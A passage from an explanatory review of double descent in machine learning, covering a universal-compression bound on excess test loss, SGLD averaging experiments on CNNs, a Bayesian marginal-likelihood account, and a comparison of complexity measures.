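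Dwivedi and colleagues instead take this to mean that double descent may result from using a non-ideal estimator. The tuned ridge results support this view, since the peak disappears when the penalty suits the data. The team also turned the measure into a practical rule for choosing the ridge penalty, which was competitive with cross-validation, especially when data were scarce.

### The universal compression bound

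*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) applies coding theory to the test loss of neural networks. It starts from the excess test loss, the cross-entropy on new data minus the lowest value any predictor could reach. This is the average number of extra nats needed to encode a new label with the trained network instead of the best possible predictor.

They compare the trained network with a Bayes predictor. Ordinary training looks for the single setting of the weights that gives the training labels the highest probability. A Bayes predictor instead averages the predictions of all settings. It gives each one a weight that depends on a prior, chosen in advance, and on how well that setting fits the data. Their theorem, from November 2026, states that the excess test loss is at most the sum of four terms:

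| Term | What it measures | As the model family grows |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation and shift | how much the trained network's excess loss changes because the true distribution is outside the family | can rise or fall |
| Batch regret | the worst-case loss that even the best predictor must accept because it doesn't know the true parameters | never falls |
| Prior cost | the extra worst-case loss from the chosen prior | can rise or fall |
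| Trained-versus-Bayes gap | the largest amount by which the trained network does worse than the Bayes predictor, over all true distributions in the family | can rise or fall |

The proof adds and subtracts these quantities without assuming that the network is smooth or that its parameters are identifiable. Batch regret can't fall as the family grows, because the larger family includes every distribution in the smaller one and its worst case is at least as bad. Batch regret therefore can't account for the second descent, and Cheng and Spiegel hypothesise that the gap accounts for most of it.

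The linear regression example shows how the gap can contain the peak. For equal-variance inputs with normally distributed weights and noise, the Bayes predictor is ridge regression with the best penalty. The minimum-norm solution serves as the trained model. With the same signal and noise as before, and squared error in place of cross-entropy, the excess errors are:

| Parameters per example | Minimum-norm solution | Bayes predictor | Gap |
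|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 1.1 | 2.59 | 0.43 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

The Bayes predictor's error rises steadily, and the whole peak is in the gap.

Cheng and Spiegel illustrate the same idea with a histogram that predicts a yes-or-no label from one input. It is fitted to 64 training examples, and each bin predicts a probability of 0.05, 0.5 or 0.95, with 0.5 for an empty bin. The true probabilities are 0.05, 0.95, 0.5 and 0.5 on four equal intervals. By a rough calculation, the excess loss peaks at about 0.32 nats near 80 bins and then falls towards 0.25 as more bins are added. A bin with one example always predicts 0.05 or 0.95, which is often wrong. The second descent happens because, with many more bins than examples, most bins are empty and predict 0.5, which is much safer.

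### The compression experiments

To test the idea on networks, Cheng and Spiegel trained five-layer CNNs on CIFAR-10 at 13 widths from 1 to 64, with 20% of the labels replaced at random. At each width, they trained eight networks with SGD for 200,000 steps. They approximated the Bayes predictor with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to every gradient step so that the weights keep moving between plausible settings. They averaged the predicted probabilities over ten snapshots from each of eight such runs.

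The test loss of the individual SGD networks peaked near the interpolation threshold, whereas the SGLD average had no pronounced peak. The approximation term could have contributed to this difference, so a repeat of the experiment used entirely random labels and widths up to 128. With these labels, a network can represent the true distribution by giving every class a probability of 1/10, so the approximation term is zero. At width 14, the SGD networks had an average test loss of 8.659 nats, compared with 2.303 nats for the SGLD average.

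The SGLD average thus reached $\ln 10$, the lowest possible loss for random labels. It must have given almost the same probabilities to every image, so its function variability was close to zero. The experiment fits the compression and variability accounts equally well, because both predict that the flatter function does better when the labels are random.

Averaging explains only part of the improvement. Adlam and Pennington had shown that averaging over random initial weights removes the peak in random-feature models, and Cheng and Spiegel tried the same with ordinary SGD networks. With 20% noise, averaging 32 or 64 networks gave a test error that fell steadily with width. With fully random labels, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak in test loss but did not remove it. SGLD needed only eight runs, probably because its prior and its noise, like a ridge penalty, also discourage a network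 from fitting random labels exactly.

They also compared random forests on MNIST with BART, a Bayesian model that sums many small trees. The forests' test loss peaked sharply, and more so with random labels, while BART's stayed near $\ln 10$ on random labels. But the forests were enlarged first by adding leaves and then by adding trees, the arrangement that Curth and colleagues criticise, and BART's scores weren't true Bayesian class probabilities.

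The theorem contributes less to the explanation than the experiments do. It doesn't predict that the gap peaks at the interpolation threshold or anywhere else. Cheng and Spiegel state that it separates possible contributions "without giving a tight risk formula" for deep networks. They didn't estimate the batch regret, the prior cost or the worst-case gap for any CNN. Because the theorem gives only an upper bound, the test loss could also peak or fall for reasons that the four terms don't show.

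The measured gap is also circular. With random labels, the Bayes predictor's loss is almost constant, so subtracting it from the SGD loss has to leave a peak in the same place. The SGLD average stays flat, which is more informative because it shows that a network of the same size can avoid the peak when trained differently.

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) had earlier reached a similar result without the theorem. It argues that under Bayesian averaging with a reasonable prior, performance should improve steadily as a model becomes more flexible. Averaging over weights near one solution reduced double descent, and averaging around several separately trained solutions removed it. This held for accuracy and test loss, even with many corrupted labels.

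### The Bayesian account

*Bayesian Double Descent* (Polson and Sokolov, 2024; revised September 2025) discusses the prior more directly. A Bayesian scores a model by its marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the observed data, averaged over the prior. Its negative logarithm is a description length. The marginal likelihood automatically favours simple models, because a flexible model spreads its probability over many possible datasets.

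Their example is the sequence $-1, 3, 7, 11$. Suppose one model allows only sequences with a constant step, and its starting value and step are whole numbers from $-50$ to $50$. It has $101^2$ equally likely settings, and only one produces the data, so the marginal likelihood is about 0.0001, which gives a description length of 13.3 bits. A cubic polynomial can also fit four points exactly. If each of its four coefficients had 101 equally likely values and only one combination fitted, the description length would be 26.6 bits.

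Polson and Sokolov argue that this preference for small models is compatible with the success of very large ones. In their account, the marginal likelihood compares models of different sizes, while the prior on the parameters within a model determines how well that model predicts. A large model with a prior that favours small weights can predict well even if a smaller model has a higher marginal likelihood.

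Polson and Sokolov still measure complexity by the number of parameters. They define Bayesian double descent as a fall in the risk of the Bayes predictor once the model has more parameters than there are examples. The definition doesn't require a peak or specify where one should be. They attribute the fall to the restraint imposed by the prior, whereas other accounts look for restraint in the learned function.

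Their main illustration uses the minimum-norm solution to fit polynomials of degree 1 to 50 to 20 noisy points from a sine curve. The test error was lowest at degree 5, peaked near degree 20 and fell again above degree 30. The minimum-norm solution is the Bayesian prediction if the coefficients have equal normal priors and the labels contain no noise, but the noise here had a standard deviation of 0.3. With the right noise level, the Bayes predictor in the linear regression table has neither a peak nor a second descent. So a prior can explain why a large model predicts reasonably well, but the peak in these examples comes from treating noisy labels as exact.

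### What each measure needs

| Measure | What it needs | Relation to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity, fixed features | inputs | keeps the order of the models, so the peak stays |
| Feature similarity, learned features | inputs, parameter gradients and the training loss throughout training | changes the order, so the peak can disappear |
| MDL-COMP | training inputs, signal strength and noise level | keeps the order for normal inputs and blames the estimator for the peak |
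| Trained-versus-Bayes gap | labelled test data and a second training procedure | peaks with the test loss |
| Marginal likelihood | training data and a prior | no peak required |

Only the gap, as measured in the experiments, uses test labels, so it can be used to analyse a peak that has already appeared but not to forecast one. Feature-similarity complexity can be computed without test data, but for networks it requires the whole training history, and it doesn't explain why its value should change direction at the interpolation threshold.

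For fixed features, the known cause of the peak is the near-zero singular values of the feature matrix at $N=n$. MDL-COMP uses the singular values, whereas feature similarity reduces them to a single average. For normalised features, Allerbo and Schön show that their measure depends only on the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, where the eigenvalues are first scaled to add up to 1. The tiny eigenvalues that make the fit unstable contribute almost nothing to that sum, so two feature matrices can have nearly the same complexity even if only one produces an enormous peak.
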